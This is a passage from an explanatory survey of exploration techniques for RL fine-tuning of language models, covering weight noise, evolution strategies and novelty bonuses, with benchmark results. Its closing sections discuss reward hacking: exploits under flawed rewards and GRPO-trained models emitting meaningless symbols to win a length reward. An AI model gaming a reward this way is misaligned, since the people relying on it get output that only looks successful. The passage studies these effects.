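| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

Rounding alone did not reliably help, since only one of the three formats beat 16-bit weights. The 4-bit runs also used twice the learning rate of the 16-bit LoRA run. When both used the lower rate, *QeRL* was only marginally ahead. On a harder set of problems, the fading noise improved the average results of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models but lowered those of the 7-billion-parameter model from 37.0% to 36.4%.

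### Averaging the reward over nearby models

Evolution strategies use weight noise in place of the usual gradient calculation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model in each round, added different Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each copy's weights, and scored the copies' responses. The update moves the original weights towards the noise in the copies that did well:

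$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of copies and $Z_n$ is a copy's score, normalised across the copies as GRPO normalises rewards within a group. Each copy always chooses its most likely token, so all the exploration comes from the weights and can continue even when the copies are deterministic.

Apart from the scaling of the scores, the average update follows the gradient of a smoothed reward:

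$$R_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla R_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

Smoothing can remove a narrow enough barrier. If the reward has ripples shaped like $\cos(\theta/w)$, the averaging multiplies their height by $e^{-\sigma^2/(2w^2)}$. This leaves about 1% of the height when $\sigma$ is three times $w$, but about 95% when $\sigma$ is a third of $w$. Fresh reward noise cannot smooth the landscape this way, because its average is zero at every setting of the weights.

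Evolution strategies also reward a useful change in weights more directly than Bai and colleagues' method does. In that method, all the responses in a group come from the same altered copy, and GRPO compares them only with one another. If the alteration improves every response equally, subtracting the group's average cancels the improvement. Evolution strategies compare the copies themselves, so the improved copy gets a higher score.

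Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Every method had the same number of training evaluations, and the results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Untrained | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
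| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model and used one set of settings for evolution strategies. The smallest model almost never solved a puzzle at the start, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smoothing a jagged reward explains the results, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. Countdown is also a narrow test. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning in mathematical reasoning and other areas, a weaker result than the large lead on Countdown.

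### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

Random noise wastes much of its effort on changes that lead nowhere. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead gave a bonus to responses that differed from the others in their group. They summarised each response as a vector $h_i$, the average of the model's internal activations while processing it, and set the reward to

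$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top\Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same vector and the eighth is unrelated to them. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the bonus term is about 1 for the unusual response and 1/7 for each of the others. It stays high while that kind of response remains rare, which gives the policy time to learn it, and shrinks as it becomes common.

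On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained version with 256. On all three tests, training with the bonus preserved or improved the untrained model's pass@k for large $k$, while GRPO lowered it. In exchange, the model trained with the bonus was slightly less accurate with few attempts.

The method relies on the model itself to measure how much responses differ. When Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus only to pick varied responses from a model they had not trained further, it helped strong models most and sometimes hurt weak ones. It also failed to help when the responses came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text counts as novel. Adding more randomness can therefore make directed exploration worse.

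### Has anyone compared these methods with reward noise?

The existing comparisons come from games and simulated control. In a MountainCar test by Ma and colleagues, reward noise beat a noisy network. Aenugu tried both random reward bonuses and random changes to the policy just before softmax, and reported that either could greatly improve exploration in several Atari games.

None of the language-model studies above used reward noise as a baseline. Wei and colleagues reached 90.76% on GSM8K with reward noise, and *QeRL* reached 90.8% with fading weight noise, both with Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters. But the models scored 84.91% and 76.3% respectively before fine-tuning, so the two experiments differed in more than the noise. Without any added noise, *QeRL*'s 16-bit run that trained all the weights scored slightly higher than both.

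### What happens when the reward is wrong?

A higher sampling temperature makes rare exploits more common, along with rare useful methods. Lowering the temperature for later tokens would not prevent this if the exploit is an opening phrase.

An entropy bonus stops the policy from settling on a single exploit, but it does not favour correct answers. If an exploit and a correct answer both earn a reward of 1, the exploit could become more common because it can be worded in more ways. The version of REPO that Petrenko and colleagues tested pushes the policy harder towards rare responses that earn a reward, so it would do the same for rare wrong answers that are rewarded by mistake.

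Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies with a flawed reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers by rewarding it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. When trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none, the model sometimes answered with a few meaningless symbols. It never did so when trained using evolution strategies, although they used no KL penalty and reached similar rewards. The experiments with weight noise and quantisation did not test a deliberately faulty verifier.

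One explanation is that an exploit gets a high average score over nearby models only if it keeps working when the weights change slightly. This would protect against fragile exploits, but not against one as simple as a phrase that every nearby model can produce. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of reward.

A novelty bonus can introduce its own error by rewarding wrong answers for being unusual. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* warns that such bonuses can change which policy is best. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without reward hacking when there is no reliable verifier.

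A novelty bonus could also help a policy stop using an exploit, but only if the policy still samples honest answers and those answers are already good. Suppose seven of eight responses use an exploit that earns a reward of 1, the eighth is honest, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the bonus, each exploit response earns about 1.014, so the honest answer must be correct more than 91% of the time to earn more on average.
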